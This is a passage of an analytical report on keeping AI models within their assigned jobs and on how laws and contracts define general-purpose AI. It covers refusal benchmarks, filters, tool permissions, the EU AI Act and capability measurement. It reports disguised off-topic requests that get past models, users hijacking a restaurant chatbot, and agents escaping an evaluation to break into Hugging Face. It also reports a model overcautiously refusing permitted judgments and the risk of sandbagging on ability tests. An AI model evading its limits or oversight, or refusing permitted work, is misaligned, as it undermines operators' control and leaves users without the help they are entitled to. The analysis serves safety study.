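| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 64 |
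| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 24 |

The 12 open models in the main comparison refused an average of about 70% of the plain off-topic questions and 26% of the disguised ones. The pattern was similar in Chinese and Hindi. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Qwen-3's reasoning versions refused an average of 50% of the plain off-topic questions, compared with 74% for the ordinary versions, but one 30-billion-parameter reasoning version refused 93% of the disguised ones.

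The best closed models did far better, but Lei and colleagues warn that a high score isn't enough to call a model safe for a stated job. When they disguised a programming question further, both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered it.

Answering one question it should have refused also made an assistant more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues sent another question to a human-resources assistant that had just answered a disguised one. With Llama-3.3 as the model, refusals of disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and refusals of plain ones fell from nearly 100% to 53%. The initial 69% was far above the model's average of 4% across all 21 jobs, so a pharmacy can't assume that a published average applies to its own help desk.

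### Two remedies and their cost

Lei and colleagues tried adding a sentence after each customer message. One version told the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. The other asked it to rewrite the customer's question in its shortest form and then respond, which tends to strip off the disguise. The table gives the change in the overall English score, in points:

| Model | Return to the instructions | Restate the question |
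|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | +41.1 | +23.3 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | +26.8 | +18.1 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | +14.9 | +16.7 |
| Mistral (24B) | +7.7 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −8.5 | +3.7 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | −12.7 | −6.4 |

When reminded of its instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of the questions within its job. Where scores fell, it was often because the model had begun to refuse questions it should have answered. With the same reminder, Flash-Lite answered 57% of the questions within its job, down from 97%, and Mistral answered 19% in Hindi, down from 67%.

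Suppose the help desk runs on GPT-5 and receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 300 are plainly off-topic and 50 are off-topic but disguised. At the measured rates, it would answer about 23 of those 350 and wrongly turn away about 92 of the other 9,650. If it restated each question first, it would answer about 16 and wrongly turn away about 154. Restating would therefore prevent about seven off-topic answers a month but turn away about 60 more customers with proper questions. That isn't worthwhile if the off-topic answers are about algebra homework, but it may be if they explain how to get around a prescription requirement.

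Someone determined to get an answer can also keep trying. If each disguised attempt on GPT-5 had an independent 37% chance of working, five attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.1, the same person would need nearly 50 attempts to reach the same chance of success. Instructions therefore slow such a person down and give the pharmacy more time to notice.

The test covers only clear cases. The checkers replaced any job question they disagreed about, and an algebra exam question is plainly outside a medical scheduler's job. A pharmacy's difficult messages are harder to classify, such as a question about the dog's tablets or a neighbour's prescription, and the refusal rates for these may be quite different.

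### Newer models in assigned roles

The published OffTopicEval scores stop at models from 2025, but researchers have since run related tests on newer ones. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in five roles, such as tutor, financial adviser and web agent bound by company policies. Other AI models played plausible users with awkward aims, such as a student whose assignment is due in an hour, rather than attackers. Each model had 240 conversations in each role.

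Models tended to fail when the role required them to withhold help the user asked for, as when a tutor must not give a complete solution. The pharmacy's most important rules also require withholding help, because customers will press hardest for the dose that the help desk isn't supposed to give. Ghate and colleagues also found that models can break the same instructions in opposite ways. When the role was a menacing character in a game, the open models carried on after the player signalled discomfort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped playing the character.

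In *ScopeBench* (2026), the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was again too cautious. It declined to judge 1,166 statements about cultural norms, or 20.5% of one task, and suggested consulting an anthropologist. None of the 20 other models evaded more than 0.9%. Haiku declined because it treated these judgments as outside its role, not because it lacked the knowledge, so a buyer could easily mistake the refusals for sensible modesty.

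### Filters on messages

A filter is a separate program that checks messages before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. It limits what gets through regardless of how the model would have responded. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes one at a public archive of protein structures. A brief call to a language model sorts each incoming message into on-topic or off-topic, and only on-topic messages go on to a search of the archive's documentation. The main model also has instructions to indicate when the documentation doesn't answer the question and to refer the user to the staff.

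A filter can miss off-topic messages and block proper ones. If it caught 95% of the pharmacy's 350 off-topic messages and wrongly blocked 3% of the rest, it would stop about 330 off-topic messages and 290 proper ones. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past a filter built on a similar model. Suppose the instructions stop 63% of disguised requests and the filter stops 90%. If they fail independently, about 4% get past both, but if every request the filter misses also gets past the model, 10% do. The pharmacy has to test the instructions and filter together to find out which figure is closer.

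*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates a filter that checks the model's internal activity instead of the words of the request. It treats a request outside the assistant's job as an out-of-distribution input. This might help detect disguised requests, if the model's internal activity during algebra is much the same however someone words the problem.

Output filters are easier to build when the pharmacy can say exactly what they should look for. A short program could find every milligram figure in a reply and compare it with the reference table. It would miss phrases like "take a couple more", but a tester could work out in advance what it would and wouldn't catch.

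### Tools and permissions

Restricting a system's tools and permissions limits what it can do, but not what it can say. If the help desk can look up orders but has no means of issuing refunds, no customer can talk it into issuing one. Such restrictions come closest to the interaction checker's form, which had no field for a cattle drug.

Holding a model to a stated range of uses matters most for agents, because a model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out with tools. *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety* (2026) tested models with access to tools in six fields, in roles such as monitoring the safety of a drug trial. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) follows it up by giving a model the same underlying request with and without tools. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026)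 cites a test of 16 agents in which none scored above 60% for overall safety. The agents scored much lower on the safety of their behaviour (30.4%) than on the safety of their content (68.4%).

Software outside the model can check each action before it happens. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that turns a page of written policy into such checks. For an office messaging service, one rule forbids the agent from sending a message with a web address the user didn't mention. Bensalem and colleagues report that a similar system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, and that another, Agent-C, never broke its rules in tests based on shops and airlines.

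These rules can still be wrong or incomplete. In the messaging tests, one *NOMOS* rule could read the recipient's name in only one of the tools, so the program had to make a second version for the others. A permitted tool can also do harm. For example, a help desk that is allowed to email customers can email them bad advice.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a support agent only the tools that belong to its role. In the published transcript, which used Claude Opus 4.7, a customer asked for a refund above the agent's $500 limit. The agent opened a ticket for someone more senior and never called the refund tool. The graders still failed this run and two others out of ten, because the agent's final message described the platform's inner workings to the customer and treated its own role policy as an attempted attack. A pharmacy therefore needs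 to test what an agent tells customers as well as whether it stays within its permissions.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of limits is enough for an agent, because some relevant facts only become available later. A filter that reads "please refund order 812" can't detect that the order had already been refunded yesterday, but the order system can check at the time of payment. They propose separate checks on the plan, on current conditions and on the action while it is under way. If each check works 99% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. They also propose an operational design domain for agents, which determines whether an agent may act at all in the current conditions. Within that domain, a separate "autonomy envelope" sets how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use, and how long it may run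 before a checkpoint.

Permissions depend on the software that enforces them, and agents may find a way around it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside the evaluation the company had placed them in.

### Removing a capability from the model

The remaining limit is to make the model unable to do the unwanted thing. A developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data, or train the finished model further until the ability seems to be gone. Of the four limits, only this one would still hold if someone replaced the harness, the instructions and the filters.

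OpenAI didn't remove Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities, and trusted testers could still use them. Removing an ability completely is hard because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. For example, information about which doses of a sleeping pill are safe also shows roughly which are unsafe, and a help desk's customers need both.

It is also hard to confirm, because a low test score may mean only that something is blocking the ability. Astra, for example, restored a blocked ability in a small open model by editing a tiny share of its parameters. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to modify, outsiders can look for similar edits. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects that outsiders will be able to remove most built-in safety measures from such models.

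### Keeping three properties apart

Aguirre, a physicist, would apply limits when developers decide what to build. He describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without supervision), generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks systems that are high in only one of these are the least problematic, and that systems high in two are manageable with considerable effort. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable model that only answers questions isn't autonomous. He defines full AGI as a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts, and he wants developers not to build one until they can show that they can control it.

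He would enforce this mainly through liability. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and everyone in the supply chain could be liable. Developers could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by making a safety case that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Limits on the computing power used to train and run models would serve as a backstop, and regulators would later add licences.

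An advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to list tasks. The help desk would count as passive while it only answered questions, but would lose some of that protection if the pharmacy let it order stock and issue refunds unattended. But all three properties come in degrees and are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes in a note that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. To make a model autonomous, a customer often needs only software that feeds the model's answers back to it and carries out its suggestions. He suggests deliberately building models that plan poorly, or question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do, though either would make the product less useful.

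For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, which he defines as the probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, so they could probably write such a proof for a program that checks permissions long before they could write one for the model behind it.

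### Users who want the whole model

Many people like general-purpose models because they are general, and some will get around any limit. In March 2026, users found that Pepper, the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer programming questions. The company stopped this, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026). But *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) reports that in June developers released a coding tool that used Pepper as its model. They said Pepper was still live, and they were looking at the chatbots of IKEA, Sephora and other shops.

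The law may not deter them much. Lawyers interviewed for Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* thought it highly unlikely that this was a federal crime, since anyone may use the chatbot for free. Chipotle could perhaps sue them for breaching its terms of use.

A defender of limits can point out that these people had plenty of general models to choose from and wanted one that somebody else was paying for. A business that restricts its chatbot therefore takes little from its customers. It only has to make hijacking more trouble than it is worth, and requiring a login and capping the number of messages would go much of the way. This answer is good enough for a restaurant, but it doesn't help Aguirre, who wants the most powerful combination to be unavailable everywhere, because people would try much harder to get something that nobody sells.

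Aguirre replies that people mostly want the results, and that narrower tools can deliver nearly all of them. AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He admits that medical progress would be slower without AGI and considers this a real drawback, which would affect people who are ill in the meantime. He still thinks waiting is better, because humanity could get the benefits later but could not undo a catastrophe.

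He also relies on only a few companies making the specialised chips for training the largest models. Governments could enforce limits through those companies without watching every user, and users can't bypass a limit to reach a system that nobody has built. Aguirre expects the caps on computing power to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, because smaller groups could then build such systems themselves. He wants governments to use the time they gain to develop better means of control.

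## How laws and contracts have defined a general system

A government must define which models count as general-purpose before it can inspect, license or cap them. Researchers can publish an ability profile and let readers decide what counts as general, but a regulator needs a yes or no for each model. Two companies need the same if their contract changes when one of them builds AGI.

### The European Union's definition

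The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most AI systems by their use, so software that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than a spam filter. A general-purpose model has no single use, so lawmakers had to define such models and write separate rules for them. *Article 51*, which covers the riskiest of these models, relies on the definition in Article 3(63). That article defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and "is capable of competently performing a wide range of ...", however its maker sells it. The definition also requires that other developers can build the model into a variety of products. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

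This definition is close to what most people mean by the term, but it gives a tester little to measure. Lawmakers did not say how much generality is significant, how well a model has to do a task to be competent at it, or what makes two tasks distinct. Translating from Spanish and translating from Portuguese could be one task or two, and a model's range looks wider if they are counted as two.

Under Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns to predict parts of the data, such as the next word. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, but few people would call it competent at a wide range of tasks.

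Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. In Article 3, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only the meaning of "safety component" and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments don't delay the duties of general-purpose model makers. The new wording on safety components shows how much easier it is to define a product that has a specific purpose. The definition depends partly on whether a component's intended purpose, as stated by its maker, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A lift manufacturer can state the purpose of an emergency brake, but the maker of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to state.

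A company whose model meets the definition must document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must also tell businesses that build on the model about its intended tasks, abilities and limitations. This should help the pharmacy that buys a help desk, although a description of intended tasks won't help much if it is as broad as OpenAI's advertisements for Astra.

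*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

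### Computing power as a stand-in for generality

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explained in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) how it would apply the definition. It decided that listing the capabilities a model must have or the tasks it must be able to do was "not feasible". Instead it relied on the amount of computation used in training and the kind of output the model produces, both of which a developer can check without running a test.

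Under the Commission's criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

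training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 17 trillion tokens. The Commission considers this much computation typical for a model of that size trained on a lot of data, so the threshold roughly corresponds to the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98.

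The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the threshold tenfold after concluding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which the law wasn't meant to cover. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

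The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. Its examples show how the exceptions work:

| What the developer trained the model on or for | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but it can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does little else |
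| Writing and singing songs | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does little else |
| Playing chess | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The transcription model meets the criterion because it generates text. To exempt it, the Commission has to ask whether the model can do a wide range of tasks, which is the question the criterion was supposed to replace. The criterion works well for ordinary chatbots, whose makers are unlikely to dispute that they are general, but in unusual cases the developer and the regulator must still argue over the Act's wording. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission says it may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, has no newer ones on the subject.

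Training compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a finished model. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The pharmacy could therefore train its help desk further on old conversations without taking on OpenAI's duties. But a tiny edit, like the one Astra made to a small open model, can greatly raise test scores and still stay far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a proposal to judge modified models by changes in their behaviour instead.

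The EU also uses compute to identify models that pose a "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of models in this category must also test for serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

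The 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, even though the models that count as "most advanced" change over time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Without an update, the category will gradually fill with models that are no longer among the most advanced. This matters only if the aim is to regulate the leading models rather than every model above a given level of ability, because older models don't become safer when newer ones overtake them.

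### A direct test of "significant generality"

The Joint Research Centre also asked outside experts whether the EU could measure generality itself. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test based on ADeLe, the battery that rates models by the difficulty of the questions they can answer. Some of these researchers had helped to create ADeLe.

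They started with 14 abilities from earlier research and kept the four they thought most relevant to the legal definition: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They left out memory, vision, planning and social understanding, among others, and said that a different selection might be defensible. The procedure then has four steps:

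1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use.
2. Exclude any model that can't take instructions for a variety of tasks, such as one that only plays chess.
3. For each ability, find the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. Combine the results, either by averaging them and comparing the average with a threshold, or by requiring a pass in a minimum number of abilities, such as three of the four.

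Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 models. The table shows the eight with the highest arithmetic means, and whether they would count as general-purpose at three possible thresholds:

| Model | Average ability | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (14B) | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
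| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.1 (405B) | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.2 (90B) | 3.63 | Yes | No | No |

The other seven scored between 0.57 and 2.85. Eight models therefore pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Using the geometric or harmonic mean instead changes none of these results, because the models' scores on the chosen abilities were fairly even. The choice of mean mattered much more for GPT-5's uneven profile in *A Definition of AGI*.

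At a threshold of 4.0, GPT-4o fails and a distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the distilled models by training small models to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, and millions of people used it for all kinds of work. Most of them would be puzzled by a definition under which the small model is general and GPT-4o is narrow.

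The choice of abilities probably explains much of this. DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o doesn't do, and the test has separate scales for logical and quantitative reasoning but none for knowledge. Small reasoning models tend to be good at logic but know relatively little. If the average included ADeLe's five knowledge scales, the order of the two might be reversed.

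Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of about 4.0 captures the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But in their own results, GPT-4o's three averages are 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84, so the highest threshold it can pass on their chart, which uses steps of 0.25, is 3.75. This is presumably a slip, but it shows that experts who picked a threshold to match their intuitions set it too high for their own example to pass.

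A threshold's exact position matters more when more models are near it. A regulator could set the threshold anywhere between 2.9 and 3.6 without changing which of the 15 models it covers, but raising it from 3.6 to 3.75 would exclude three of them. Putting the threshold in a gap would be sensible, but new models soon fill gaps, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties could aim to keep its model just below the threshold.

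It is also unclear what share of people 4.0 corresponds to. Burden and colleagues want each level to match a known share, such as one in 1,000 at level 3, which implies one in 10,000 at level 4. ADeLe's original rule of thumb implies one in 1,000 at level 4. Either is a high standard for a model that the law requires only to be competent. To calibrate the scale, Burden and colleagues recommend giving people hundreds of questions for each ability. They would have to extrapolate for the hardest questions, because directly confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question requires testing about 100,000 people.

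The test and the Commission's criterion can classify the same model differently. Meta trained its 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on up to nine trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That makes it general-purpose by the Commission's criterion, unless someone shows that it is an exception. But its average ability was 2.35, so it would fail the test at any threshold of 3.0 or above.

Of the two, the ability test is closer to the wording of the law, but the compute criterion is easier to apply and harder to cheat. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model do badly on an ability test, and Burden and colleagues propose controlled test conditions to prevent this. They leave the choice of threshold to the authorities. This seems right, because better measurement could show more exactly how general a model is, but not how much generality should bring a company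 under the law.

### Lists of dangerous capabilities

AI developers' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities instead of defining what makes a system general. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

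With a list, testers know what to look for and engineers know what to guard against. A list can also cover a narrow system, such as a tool that only does biology, and nobody has to decide whether GPT-4o is general.

The weakness of a list is that someone has to choose the entries, and companies have chosen differently. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. Their technology was similar, so the difference presumably reflects their judgment about which harms are severe and measurable enough to track.

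Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of skills. A model that is fairly good at finding software flaws and fairly good at impersonating an employee might stay below both thresholds but still get into an office network by combining the two skills, when neither would be enough alone. And a capability threshold doesn't measure what a model tends to do. Cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in was alarming because the agents used the skill on a target outside their test.

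These lists also leave out most of the pharmacy's concerns. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A help desk that recommends the wrong dose to ten customers a month would fall far below that level. So a model can pass every threshold in such a framework without anyone having shown it is fit for a particular job.

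Rules that list dangerous capabilities can miss ones nobody anticipated, and this gap is the hardest to close. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, and also requires companies that sign it to look for others. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly proposes combining legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities with mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, because their capabilities "may be novel".

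In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limiting overall ability instead. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such a limit could cover capabilities that nobody has listed, but it would need a scale of overall intelligence, and the companies would have to agree on which abilities to include and how to weight them. The same 14-billion-parameter model could be above or below GPT-4o depending on what they chose.

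### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, licensed only technology from before AGI. OpenAI had promised to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity and didn't want an investor to own it. OpenAI used its charter's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and said its board would decide when it had built one.

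This gave OpenAI a strong interest in whether it had achieved AGI. Its board could have ended Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that it had, and the definition was loose enough to support either conclusion. Nobody had listed the economically valuable jobs or said how to weigh them, so "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed the year before to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than generality but has little to do with it. A narrow system that designed one extremely successful drug might qualify, while a system as versatile as a person might not if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. Because the reported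 test required only that systems be capable of generating the profits, the companies could still have disagreed about how much a system would earn.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised the arrangement in October 2025. Their joint announcement said that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue only until the panel had confirmed AGI. The panel meant that OpenAI would no longer judge its own case, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI. One provision used computing power, a familiar substitute for such a definition. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

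The clause lasted another six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compares two official statements. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". On April 27, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

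The April statement doesn't mention AGI in those terms. Willison concluded that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the condition on the payments had been removed, and iClarified (2026) noted that the licence and the payments now follow a fixed timeline.

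When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, his words no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Five months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have led to a dispute over billions of dollars. The companies had tried a written definition, reportedly a sum of money, and a panel of experts, but found it easier to agree on dates.

### Frontier models in American law

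American lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, rather than all general-purpose models. California's S.B. 53 combines several of the approaches above. The governor signed it in September 2025, after vetoing S.B. 1047 the year before. It covers models that developers trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In practice, the law's reach depends mostly on these compute and revenue thresholds, since a court will rarely have to decide whether a model that large is general.

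In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major federal proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require a measure of capability as well as a list of models. Epoch AI's index, for example, has no natural zero, so a limit on growth could be set in points per year but not as a percentage. Even then, new test results can shift old scores, so a company could exceed the limit without changing its model.

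## How far lists of tasks understate change in capability

A regulator who wants to limit how fast capability grows and a pharmacy considering replacing its help desk both have to compare models from different years. The usual method is to give each new model the same list of tasks. Suppose the pharmacy wrote 200 questions in 2025 and its model answered 150 (75%) correctly. A year later, a new model answers 196 (98%) correctly. The real change in capability could be larger or smaller than this 23-point rise suggests.

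The change in capability could be larger than the change in score because the test is now close to saturation. The ARC-AGI-3 games reached saturation within six months of launch. The questions also cover only what the pharmacy thought of in 2025. If the new model can identify loose pills from a photograph and the old one couldn't, the score doesn't reflect that. A small gain on single questions can also become a large gain on a job with many steps.

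The real change could also be smaller than the test results suggest. Perhaps 30 of the 50 questions that the old model missed have since appeared, with answers, on a website for pharmacy students, and the new model trained on them. Test questions also tend to include every relevant fact in one message, whereas customers leave things out. A model might get a question right on the day of the test and wrong the next morning. It may also lack abilities that aren't on the list. Todd doubts that even full marks on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* would amount to AGI, because some abilities missing from that list are hard to benchmark.

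One list can have several of these faults at once, and they don't cancel out in any predictable way.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose the pharmacy wants an agent to sort out rejected insurance claims. Each claim takes 20 steps, such as finding the prescription, checking the customer's policy and filling in a new form, and one wrong step spoils the claim. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps fail independently, the whole claim succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. The table also shows a job of 200 steps:

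| Success per step | Job of 20 steps | Job of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

On a list of single steps, the improvement from 90% to 99% is a gain of nine percentage points. In the shop, it turns an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. The next improvement, to 99.9%, is even easier to miss. On a 200-question test, the tester would expect two mistakes at 99% and probably none at 99.9%, a difference that could easily be luck. On the 200-step job, the same improvement raises the success rate from 13% to 82%.

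Real steps don't fail independently. If the agent gets 90% of steps right and all its mistakes fall on the same tenth of claims, perhaps those from one insurer with unusual forms, 90% of claims succeed. If the mistakes are spread so that every claim gets two, no claim succeeds. So the pharmacy can't conclude much about whole claims from a 90% step score without knowing where the mistakes fall. With a 99% step score, at least 80% of claims succeed, because one mistake in every 100 steps can spoil at most one claim in five.

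Evidence suggests that models' mistakes cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Error correction also affects the success rate. Suppose the agent checks each step and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes. Its success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. An agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first attempt and repairs nine in ten mistakes therefore reaches 99% per step, and 82% on the whole claim. A test that allows only one attempt per question would not detect this improvement, because the agent's first attempts are no better.

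Checking has limits, though. An agent that also spoils 1% of its correct steps while checking them gets only 68% of claims right. Agents correct themselves best when errors show up quickly, as when a program fails to run, but a claim with the wrong policy number may not come back until three weeks later. A model that has misinterpreted a form will probably misinterpret it again when it checks.

Long jobs may also be easier to divide than short ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody could usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but teams routinely split up a month of programming. If the longest projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, then agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR,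 thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability on longer tasks directly. It pays skilled people to do a set of computer tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent about six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and METR notes that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

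The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people who set the times had about five years of experience on average, but they were new to each project. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

A buyer will usually want better odds than 50%. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

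*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 0.8, the 80% horizon is about seven hours. A pharmacy would want a success rate of at least 99% for anything involving doses, and at 99% the formula gives less than eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, so the eight-minute figure only illustrates how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

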